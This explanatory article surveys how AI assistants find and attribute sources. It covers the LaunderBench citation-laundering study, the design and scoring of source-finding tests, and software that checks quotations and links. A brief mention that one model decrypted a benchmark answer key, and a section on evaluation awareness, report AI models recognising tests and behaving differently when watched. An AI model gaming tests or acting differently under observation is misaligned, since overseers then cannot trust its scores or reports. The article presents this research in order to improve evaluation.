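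A little probability shows why copies should not count. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a page is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true. One such page raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Five pages that reached the claim independently multiply the odds by four each time:

4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 to 1, or about 99.9 per cent.

If four of the five pages copied the fifth without checking it, the odds are still 4 to 1. Some copyists may do some checking, and their copies then add a little evidence.

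Invented references can come to look real in this way. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles that match no real publication but already appear on Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Their method accepted a title as real if several papers had consistently cited it, so an invented reference that had spread far enough, like Elsevier's sample article, would pass. This is another reason their estimate may be too low.

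### Do models count the copies?

Jiao and colleagues built LaunderBench to test whether language models mistake copies for independent confirmation. It consists of 100 sets of five short web pages on 20 subjects, including who coined a famous saying. All the people, places and things are fictional, so a model cannot answer from memory.

One set of five pages is about the melting point of "Karneth bronze". Four of them, written in an authoritative tone, give it as 924°C and call the figure well established. All four cite only the fifth page, a blog by someone who melts scrap in a garage. The blogger never got a clean thermometer reading and calls the figure "just a hunch".

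The sets hide their weak source in three different structures:

- **Linear:** one page cites the next, and the chain ends at the weak source.
- **Star:** every other page cites the weak source directly, as in the bronze example.
- **Fake corroboration:** two chains of pages look separate, but both end at the same weak source.

Ninety-six of the sets have a control in which the same claim rests on at least two primary records that do not cite one another. For the bronze, these are a laboratory's heat measurements and an entry in an alloy registry. Without these controls, a model that treated every claim as doubtful would get a perfect score.

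The researchers ran twelve models in June and July 2026. They showed each model the pages in random order, noted which other page each page cited, and asked for an answer and a statement of how well established it was. They used another model to judge whether the answer presented the claim as established fact. On a sample of 72 answers, its verdicts all matched the majority verdict of five human volunteers.

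The first two columns of results show how often each model accepted the claim in this test. The last two come from a follow-up experiment with neutrally worded pages.

| Model | Weak source | Independent records | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
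| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Seven models often presented the hunch or guess as fact. GPT-4o-mini wrote that the melting point was "widely documented across multiple sources". Among the six models that did worst, 79 per cent of such answers claimed that several sources agreed. Models did worst on chains and usually best on stars. GPT-4.1 accepted 33 of the 34 claims in chains, 22 of 33 with fake corroboration and 7 of 33 in stars. Each structure had different claims, which may explain some of the difference.

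In another version of the sets, one page carried an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source. With this note present, no model accepted more than 4 per cent of the claims.

### Reading the citations or reading the tone

A model could do well on the main test by noticing that the blogger sounded unsure, without following any citations. For the follow-up experiment, Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote all the pages in the same neutral style and arranged them in 100 pairs of sets. The sets in each pair differed only in two citations, which led back to a single origin in one set and to two independent origins in the other.

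Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed their answers sharply. Claude Haiku 4.5 had accepted 2 per cent of the weakly sourced claims in the main test, but in this test it accepted 68 per cent of those with one origin. Its low acceptance rate in the main test, like that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, had depended on the wording of the weak page. When the researchers changed the original pages to describe the claim as a personal guess, no model accepted more than 4 per cent of the claims, whether they had one origin or two.

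The neutral pages are closer to what a person tracing a quotation will find, because whoever first credits Churchill with a joke seldom adds that it is only a guess. Real pages are also harder to trace because they often copy without naming their source, whereas every page in LaunderBench listed its sources.

The percentages depend on the fictional material. Claude Opus wrote the main sets, which could have favoured the Claude models. But the five most careful models accepted none of the weakly sourced claims in new sets that o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, so favouritism does not explain their results. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the four OpenAI models that did worst accepted an average of 67 per cent of the weakly sourced claims in the main sets, but 31 per cent in o3's sets and 39 per cent in Gemini's. Several of these five models were already old when the researchers tested them. Gemini 3.1 Pro,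 which they tested separately, followed the citations, accepting 18 per cent of the claims with one origin and 99 per cent of those with two.

An assistant may also never see the weak source. In a pilot with 30 sets, GPT-4o-mini accepted 2 claims when the original page, which expressed doubt, was included. When the researchers removed that page and left only the confident copies, it accepted 23. Claude Haiku accepted none with the original page and 5 without it. A search engine that ranks a blog below the pages that copied it could have the same effect.

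The results were similar in the twenty real cases. Given only pages that repeated the error, GPT-4o-mini presented it as fact in 12 cases and Claude Opus in 1, although Opus could produce some of the true stories from its training. With one page that exposed the error, the counts fell to 1 and 0. In the ten cases where the researchers showed the unsourced Wikipedia edit instead, GPT-4o-mini still accepted seven claims, treating the edit as another supporting source.

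### Passing the finding to another model

Many research systems divide the work. One model reads the pages and writes a short briefing, and another, often a cheaper one, writes the answer without seeing the pages. Jiao and colleagues tested what becomes of a finding about provenance on the way. They first asked four OpenAI models to label the sourcing of each claim, with options such as independent primary sources, a single unverified origin or circular reporting. Then they had the models answer from a briefing, with or without a label. The figures are out of 100 weakly sourced claims:

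| Model | Labelled as weak or circular | Accepted, own briefing only | Accepted, own briefing and own label | Accepted, Opus's briefing and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o recognised nearly all the weak sources when asked about them, but it usually left the problem out of its briefings and then accepted 76 of the claims. Attaching its own label cut this to 3. GPT-4o-mini's own labels helped it little because most of them were wrong. With labels from Claude Opus, all four models rejected every weakly sourced claim and accepted all 96 controls. Labels from the much cheaper GPT-5-mini worked just as well on the weak claims.

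Information about the citations was not enough by itself to make the model reject weakly sourced claims. In a separate test with the pages still in view, GPT-4o-mini accepted 22 of 30 such claims after the researchers gave it a complete map of which page cited which. It accepted none when they told it what conclusion to draw from the map.

The answering models followed their instructions even when the instructions were wrong. When GPT-4.1-mini did the labelling, it marked 41 of the 100 weak claims as independently supported. The four answering models together then accepted the claim in 159 of the resulting 164 mislabelled cases, but in none of the 236 correctly labelled ones. The reliability of the whole system therefore depends on the model that does the labelling.

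The label worked equally well as a fixed English sentence or a data field, as long as nobody rewrote it. When Opus described the sourcing in its own prose, the four models still rejected all the weak claims, but they accepted only 344 of 384 controls, because Opus sometimes added doubts of its own. People retelling a claim tend to make the opposite error and drop the doubt. Bascom only asked whether the saying about fooling all the people was Lincoln's, but later writers stated that it was.

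Each briefing in these experiments covered only one claim, so the experiments don't show whether labels would survive in a long report with hundreds of claims. The labels also had no option for one good source that many pages repeat, which is the normal case for quotations, since a genuine remark usually comes from a single speech, letter or book. Jiao and colleagues have since added a count of independent sources to fill this gap.

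## How should a source-finding test be built and scored?

The tests described so far each cover part of source-finding. AttriBench tests memory, the Tow Center used passages that an ordinary search could find, and LaunderBench replaces the web with invented pages. Their scores can't be combined, which is typical of the field. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on models that cite or quote sources and found 300 measures but no shared benchmark.

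### Six kinds of item

A fuller test would need at least these items:

| Item | Best answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation with a findable source | The speaker, work and passage | Whether the assistant can find sources at all |
| A line by an obscure author that people credit to a famous one | The obscure author | Whether it checks a popular attribution |
| A quotation with altered wording | The source and the original wording | Whether it searches for more than the exact words |
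| Real words whose source is offline | "I found none", with the places searched | Whether it settles for a near match |
| A newly written sentence | "I found none", with the places searched | Whether it invents a source |
| A claim that many pages copied from one origin | The origin, counted once | Whether it mistakes copies for confirmation |

An assistant cannot tell a newly written sentence from a real quotation whose source is offline, because a search finds nothing in either case. A grader should therefore mark the answer "no source exists" as an overclaim in both cases, even though it is true of the new sentence.

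The new sentences have to resemble the real ones in length, style and subject, or an assistant could spot them by their wording. Somebody also has to search for each one to check that no other writer has already used it.

An experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) comes close to testing offline sources. The researchers took questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search problems, and removed from the search collection every document that supported the right answer. Six models then answered an average of 6.2 per cent correctly, compared with 26.1 per cent without search. Irrelevant results may have drawn the models away from answers they already knew. But these scores don't show how much of the fall came from false answers and how much from models declining to give an answer they could not support, which would be honest in source-finding.

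A test should report abstentions separately for items with and without a findable source. *Know2Guess* (2026) does this for factual questions. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36 per cent of those it was expected to answer. Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11 per cent of the questions where it should have.

### Establishing the right answer

People writing new questions for LiveBrowseComp recorded every page they visited and assembled a chain of evidence for each answer. Other people opened the pages and checked the chain. They also had several language models suggest alternative answers, then checked these by hand to make sure each question had only one right answer. Three verifiers assessed each question without knowing who the others were, and a fourth compared their results.

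The same procedure would suit quotations, with the chain ending in a dated page image. The answer key should also list the archives the researchers searched, because an item's "offline" status depends on which ones they searched.

LiveBrowseComp excludes questions whose answers might change. A test that asks for the earliest known appearance can't exclude them, since someone may find an older text for any item. A grader using a key written in January 2026 for the Lincoln saying would have marked Bascom's letter wrong a month later, although it was the better answer. The key therefore needs a date, and a person should check any answer older than the one in the key. A narrower question, such as which article a passage came from, avoids the problem.

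### When the answer is already online

Famous misquotations make poor test items because somebody has usually published the solution. An assistant may have learned O'Toole's article in training or find it with its first search. Reading an existing investigation is good practice, but the score then measures whether the assistant can find an investigation rather than carry one out.

Memory can account for much of a score on a search test. One model in the LiveBrowseComp study answered 44.5 per cent of the BrowseComp questions without any tools, counting a question as answered if at least one of four attempts was right. The researchers then wrote 335 questions that depended on obscure facts less than 90 days old. Without search, every model scored below 2 per cent on these. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both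 sets.

An assistant can also come across the test itself while searching. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with medical exam questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. In one older set, nearly a quarter of the questions had answers that could be found online. Across the three older sets, the main agent they tested was right 96 to 98 per cent of the time after it retrieved the answer.

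The estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4 per cent is less secure. It seems to come from comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions, of which it answered 37 correctly (25 per cent), with its score on the 77 questions where it met no trace of the test, of which it answered 16 correctly (21 per cent). Chance could easily produce that difference.

Anthropic found that leaks had little effect on Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score. It identified 11 answers that had relied on leaks, blocked the pages and ran those questions again. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports a more deliberate case, in which the same model recognised the test and obtained its answers.

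Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend closed search environments, records of every page visited, and private or newly written items. New passages are easy to take from this week's newspapers. Researchers can also use old quotations if they trace ones whose origins nobody has written about and keep the results private. Sentences written for the test need the same secrecy, because once the test is public, it becomes their source.

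### The penalty for a wrong answer

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, so a wrong answer has to score lower than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues propose a rule based on a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

If the chance of being right is *p*, an answer earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

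The denominator is positive, so the result is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A well-calibrated assistant can therefore expect to gain points by answering only when its confidence exceeds *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point when *t* is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 and 9 points when it is 0.9. When *t* is 0, wrong answers carry no penalty and the rule becomes ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

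Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use the same rule on another scale. A right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, so an answer with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − *t* on average. Both scales rank assistants in the same order.

### Two assistants compared

Suppose that a test has 100 items, 40 of them without a source. Assistant A answers all 100 and gets 45 right. Assistant B answers 45, gets 40 right and abstains on the other 55. Plain accuracy favours A by 45 to 40. With *t* at 0.75, the scores are

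A: 45 − 3 × 55 = −120

B: 40 − 3 × 5 = 25.

The ranking depends on *t*:

| *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −10 | 35 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −120 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −450 | −5 |

The two assistants score the same when a wrong answer loses a tenth of a point, which corresponds to a *t* of about 0.09. At higher values of *t*, B scores higher than A. At a *t* of 0.9, however, an assistant that abstained on every item would beat both, because only 89 per cent of B's answers are right.

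Real models have failed in the same way. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

A test-maker can also widen or narrow the gap between A and B by changing the number of items without a source. If the test contained only the 60 items with a source, and all five of B's errors were among them, B would overtake A at a *t* of one third instead of 0.09. This is another reason to report results for the two groups of items separately.

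With only 100 items, A's lead of five right answers could be due to chance, but B's lead of 145 points at a *t* of 0.75 is too large for that. B's score of 25 is still uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 to 42.

### Who should choose the threshold?

The right *t* depends on how much harm a wrong attribution would do compared with no attribution. A journalist about to print a quotation might want 0.95, where one wrong answer cancels out 19 right ones. Someone looking for leads to check might accept 0.3. The person who will use the answers is therefore best placed to choose *t*, and the choice should least of all be left to a developer who has already seen the results.

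The choice of scoring rule also affects which improvements look worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This lowered Grok 4's share of right answers from 49 to 36 per cent, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject the method. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, however, the method raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.21.

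*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that any fixed penalty represents only one trade-off between accuracy and willingness to answer. Researchers should choose several values of *t* before the test and publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that readers can apply their own value of *t*.

Two simpler figures help explain a score. Coverage is the share of items that the assistant answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. B answers 45 per cent of the items and gets 11 per cent of those wrong, while A answers every item and gets 55 per cent wrong.

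Terven and colleagues trained a second model to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. On one set of quiz questions, the second model raised coverage from 20.2 per cent with a simpler filter to 30.9 per cent, and cut the error rate from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. On another set, its average score was still slightly below zero, so never answering would have scored higher.

### Scoring stated confidence

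A test can also ask for a percentage with each attribution. Suppose that Assistant A's answers look like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 70% | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

In this calibration table, the first and last columns would match if A were well calibrated, but A is much too confident at every level. The bottom row contains only ten answers, so its 10 per cent is a rough estimate.

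The Brier score reduces the same information to one number. For each answer, take the stated confidence as a fraction, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. A right answer given with 90 per cent confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. A's score is

(36 × 0.01 + 24 × 0.81 + 8 × 0.09 + 22 × 0.49 + 10 × 0.25) / 100 ≈ 0.34.

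An assistant gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence. If its real chance of being right is *p* and it states *q*, its expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest, and so best, when *q* equals *p*.

The Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell good answers from bad ones. If A had attached 45 per cent to every answer, its Brier score would have been about 0.25, better than 0.34, and it would have been perfectly calibrated overall. But the reader could not have used those percentages to decide which answers to check. Terven and colleagues lowered a model's Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189 just by rescaling its confidence, which did not change the order of its answers from most to least trusted.

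Good calibration also doesn't rule out fabrication, so the test has to count invented answers as well as measure calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that invented every answer and gave each one 0 per cent confidence would have no calibration error.

### Hedges and half-right answers

An assistant can try to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by hedging between two names, as in "Possibly Churchill, though some say Twain." If a lenient grader gives credit when either name is right and counts the answer as an abstention when neither is, the assistant can never lose points.

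One remedy is to require the assistant to either give a single lead attribution or clearly abstain, and to ignore any other names it mentions. However, this penalizes a tentative suggestion as harshly as a confident claim. If the assistant also states its confidence as a percentage, the grader can count attributions at or below a threshold *t* as abstentions, so the assistant can offer a tentative lead without penalty. Researchers can then score a single run at every *t*. Kalai and colleagues accept that their own categories of right, wrong and abstaining are too simple for hedged language.

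A test also needs a way to score half-right answers. Rosenbaum, for example, quoted words that Meredith Broussard really said but named the wrong source. Scoring this like an invented quotation seems too severe. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate citations from 1 to 5 instead of right or wrong, so a half-right citation can get a middle score.

Partial credit can bring back the incentive to guess, however. Suppose that a right author with the wrong work earns half a point and a wrong author costs 3. An assistant has a 25 per cent chance of getting both right, a 60 per cent chance of getting only the author right and a 15 per cent chance of getting neither. If it names a work, it earns on average

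0.25 + 0.60 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.10.

When the author and the work are scored as one question, an assistant that knows only the author gains by naming a work that is probably wrong. Scoring them separately, with an option to abstain on each, avoids this. The assistant can then name Broussard and say that it has not found where she said the words.

### Repeated runs and different prompts

An assistant may give different answers to the same question, as ChatGPT did in the Tow Center's test. Testers should therefore run each item several times and report the average score and how often the assistant changed the source it named.

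Counting an item as correct if any attempt succeeds would be a mistake. If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of being right, at least one of four will be right

1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup> ≈ 76 per cent

of the time. That may be a fair measure of what a model can do with a reliable checker. A user who asks once gets the right name 30 per cent of the time.

Each item also needs one version that permits abstaining and one that doesn't, because permission made a large difference in Naboulsi's experiment. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces the AA-Omniscience prompt, which has wording that suits the first version.

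Another version of the test could state the penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39 per cent. A model that did the same would lose points at a *t* of 0.75 unless it adjusted to the stated rule.

Some models abstain too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. The researchers want an abstention to include advice on where to find reliable information, and a grader could record whether it does.

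### Mistakes by automatic graders

Software that compares answers with a key can easily reject a correct one, such as "Samuel Clemens" where the key has "Mark Twain". Terven and colleagues reviewed a sample that included 62 answers their software had marked wrong, and judged 40 of them to be right. They chose the sample to include different kinds of response, so 40 out of 62 is not an estimate of the overall error rate.

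A language model can recognise alternative names but makes other mistakes. Terven and colleagues tried one as a grader, but it agreed with the expected verdict in only 44 of 56 cases, and they did not use it. Xu and colleagues measured how well automatic citation scores correlated with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An older method scored 0.41 and their own scored 0.73.

The penalty makes these mistakes affect scores more. At a *t* of 0.75, marking a right answer wrong lowers the score by 4 points, so two such mistakes would cut Assistant B's score from 25 to 17. People should check every answer marked wrong and a random sample of those marked right, without knowing which assistant gave them. Checking only the answers marked wrong would correct only the mistakes that lower scores, so every score would rise.

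### Does the model know that it is a test?

A good score applies only to the languages, archives and search tools in the test. If the assistant can detect when it is being checked, the score is also weak evidence of how honest it is the rest of the time.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently recognised tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and for every model the classifier distinguished test prompts from real-use prompts better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found that this internal distinction grew with model size across 15 models. However, such a distinction does not necessarily affect what a model does.

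The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research described an experiment that removed a model's reasoning about being tested. Covert behaviour then increased, so the model seems to have behaved better when it reasoned that it was in a test. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

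A model's output may not show whether it suspects it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that models could act on such a suspicion without ever expressing it. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic says it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often recognised the scenarios as tests, and probably did so even when it didn't mention it.

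None of these experiments covered source-finding. A model might invent fewer sources when a prompt looks like a test, or it might guess more, because most tests reward guessing.

Researchers could measure this by asking about the same quotation twice, once as an exam question and once as an ordinary request from someone writing a wedding speech. Rewording can help disguise a test. In preliminary work on mathematics questions, *Rephrasing reduces eval awareness* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally could not recognise the reworded versions as tests. The ordinary request should not mention a penalty, since that would give the test away, but researchers can still apply one when scoring the answers.

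If an assistant invents more sources in one version than in the other, its behaviour depends on the setting. If the rates are the same, it may still have recognised both versions as tests. Checking a sample of attributions from real conversations, with the users' permission, would better show how it behaves when it has no reason to expect a check.

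## What can software check before the reader sees an answer?

Testing shows how often an assistant invents sources, but it does not stop them from reaching readers. Developers can also run ordinary software on an answer before the reader sees it. A simple program can determine with near certainty whether a document contains a string of words. Deciding whether the document supports a claim usually takes judgement, and programs that attempt this make mistakes.

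### Printing only words that a document contains

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind system that forced a language model to quote exactly. The system sent the user's question to Google Search and put text from the resulting pages into the model's input. The model then wrote a claim, a document title and a quotation, with special markers around each. Inside the quotation, the software let the model choose only tokens that continued a passage in the document, so every finished quotation was a verbatim copy.

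The restriction was necessary because, without it, the largest model copied perfectly only about 75 per cent of the time after brief training in the format.

An answer can quote its source exactly and still be bad. Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it. The best versions of GopherCite met both criteria on 80 per cent of a set of factual questions and 67 per cent of a set that called for explanations. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, 59.3 per cent of answers met both, but only 22.2 per cent were true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such answers. GopherCite can't support the true answer with a quotation if no web page states that Red Bull cannot make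 wings grow.

The model also wrote its answer before its quotation. The probability of the two together is

P(answer | question, pages) × P(quotation | answer, question, pages),

so the model was choosing a quotation to fit an answer it had already given. The quotation might support that answer without being the reason for it.

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) tried to make models quote from memory instead. Their program cut each answer into overlapping strings of 25 characters and calculated what share of them appeared in a stored copy of Wikipedia. They had a model answer each question several times, paired the answers, and trained the model to prefer the one in each pair that quoted more. The share rose from 34.9 to 54.5 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

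This training encourages quoting but doesn't guarantee anything. The phrase "the award a record six times" is 28 characters long and appears in Wikipedia's account of a basketball prize. A model could put it after the wrong player's name, and the phrase would still count as quoted. The lookup also returns only yes or no, so the reader can't use it to find which article contains the words.

In some current products, software copies the quoted text. With Anthropic's citation feature, a developer supplies documents, software splits them into sentences, and the model indicates which sentences it is citing. The software then extracts those sentences from the documents. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, the results are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Willison compares the feature to a pattern that Matt Yeung had called "Deterministic Quoting",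 which was hard for developers to build themselves.

The guarantee covers only the citations the feature returns, and the feature may return none. In a recipe for extracting facts into named fields, Anthropic tells developers to check that every field has a citation, because the software does not ensure it.

Checking quotations against the cited books would have exposed Steven Rosenbaum's errors in quoting Lisa Feldman Barrett and Meredith Broussard. It could not have shown that, of the two quotations, only Broussard's was real.

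Exact matching also rejects genuine quotations when a scan contains a misread letter or a line break splits a word. A program can allow for small differences, but this weakens the guarantee. If it accepts strings that are 85 per cent alike, a quotation that drops "not" from a 60-character sentence will still pass, because only four characters, including a space, have changed.

### Keeping the model away from the record

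A reference contains names, dates and numbers that a model can easily corrupt while copying. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, avoids this by having a program copy the record. His system connects an assistant to DBLP, a database of more than six million computer science publications:

1. The model reads an informal reference, such as "Devlin paper from 2018", and searches DBLP for it.
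2. It chooses a record and gives the program that record's DBLP key.
3. The program fetches the record directly from DBLP and changes only the label that links it to the manuscript.
4. When the list is complete, the program writes it to a file and tells the model only where the file is.

Szeider tested this on 104 deliberately vague references, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. He compared it with ordinary web search and with a version in which the model searched DBLP but typed out the records itself. These are the averages of three runs:

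| Result | Web search | DBLP, typed by the model | DBLP, copied by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect entry | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With web search, the model changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" and sometimes made up page numbers. In this test, access to DBLP removed false details even when the model wrote out the records itself. Having the program copy the records mainly made them complete.

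Neither version solved the problem of choosing the right paper. About one in six of the entries that the program copied had no errors but described the wrong paper. Szeider blames ambiguous references such as "Chaki ieee25", which could fit several papers, and suggests that the assistant ask the user which one they mean, which it could not do in the test.

The conditions were also favourable, because every paper came from DBLP, the same database that supplied the correct answers. No comparable database covers all quotations. But an assistant that finds a newspaper page in an archive could still have a program copy the title, date and page number from the archive's record.

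### Telling dead links from invented ones

Assistants that search the web usually give links, which software can check by requesting each page. A failed request doesn't show whether the page has disappeared or never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to tell these cases apart. They counted a dead link as invented if the archive had never saved a page at that address. They did not count a link as dead if the site had only refused the program access.

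Ten models and research agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered up to 100 research questions and gave about 23,000 links. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 per cent of the links were dead, and 3 to 13 per cent were dead and had no archived copy.

Rao and colleagues call the second range a conservative lower bound, but it could be too high. The archive doesn't save every page, and a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as invented. Let *h* be the share of links that are dead with no archived copy, *s* the share that are dead but archived, and *a* the chance that the archive had saved a real page before it disappeared. The share that is really invented is then about

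*h* − *s*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

The last column below assumes, for illustration, that *a* is two-thirds:

| Model or agent | Dead | Dead, no archived copy | Invented, if *a* is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.8% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 10.1% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent | 18.5% | 13.3% | 10.7% |

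Gaps in the archive could explain most of the low rates of invented links but not the high ones. The archive had no copy of any dead link from GPT-4o or three other OpenAI models. If these links had led to real pages that later disappeared, the archive should have saved some of them. The count may also have missed some invented links because their addresses happened to work.

Rao and colleagues report that research agents invented 10.7 per cent of their links, compared with 4.8 per cent for models that ran a simpler search. The difference comes entirely from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented links at a lower rate than the average for the simpler systems. Developers have since replaced all ten systems.

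### Sending broken links back to the model

Rao and colleagues then built the check into a small tool called urlhealth and let three models use it to correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The real improvement was probably smaller, because the tool could not classify 10 to 20 per cent of the links. Many sites block automated requests or hide their pages behind a paywall. When the researchers opened 600 such links from earlier answers in a real browser, 11 per cent were dead. If that also held after correction, GPT-5.1 would have had about another

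19.7% × 0.11 ≈ 2.2%

of links that were dead but unclassified. Its rate would then be nearer 3 per cent than 0.6, which is still far below 16.

The model also has to act on the warning. In a preliminary trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, 48 invented links remained.

The experiment did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A model that has to supply a working link can choose any live page on the subject, and in earlier tests, working, relevant links often did not support the sentences citing them. Replacing a dead link with such a page makes the error harder to notice, because the dead link would have alerted the reader to a problem.

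A stricter rule would let the assistant cite only pages it has opened. Rao and colleagues suggest this as a future direction, and a program could enforce it by comparing each link with the log of the search. The rule would stop the model from inventing addresses, but the model could still cite an opened page for something the page doesn't contain.

### Checkers that flag real papers

Software can also look up the titles, authors and identifiers in a reference list. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no existing work. A reader's question prompted him to check the result. The corrected version of November 2026, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reports 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 per cent.

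The first program read the references from PDF files. The extracted text sometimes lost the space after a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, so the program joined the identifier to the following words and looked up an address that did not exist. It also mistook fragments of tables and captions for references. It flagged 939 citations, at least 652 of which were real works, and missed all 13 fabrications. Nine of those fabrications were in papers from which the program had extracted no references.

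For the second audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files and recorded "not found" separately from "not checked", so a database's failure to respond no longer counted as evidence that a paper didn't exist. His estimate of 0.14 per cent is still uncertain, because 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers, and a different set of 50 papers could easily have included no such papers, or several. No one else checked his judgements.

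Nine of the fabrications were what İlter calls "chimeric" references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One had the correct identifier for the paper "Self-Refine", but its authors were made up and its title had "with GPT-4" added. A program that only tests whether the identifier works would accept it. Comparing authors exposed only two of the nine, partly because the altered titles often kept the search from finding the real paper.

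In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five public checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, such as an unresolved DOI or the wrong authors.

| Checker | Problems caught, out of 33 | Good references flagged, out of 71 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
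| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |

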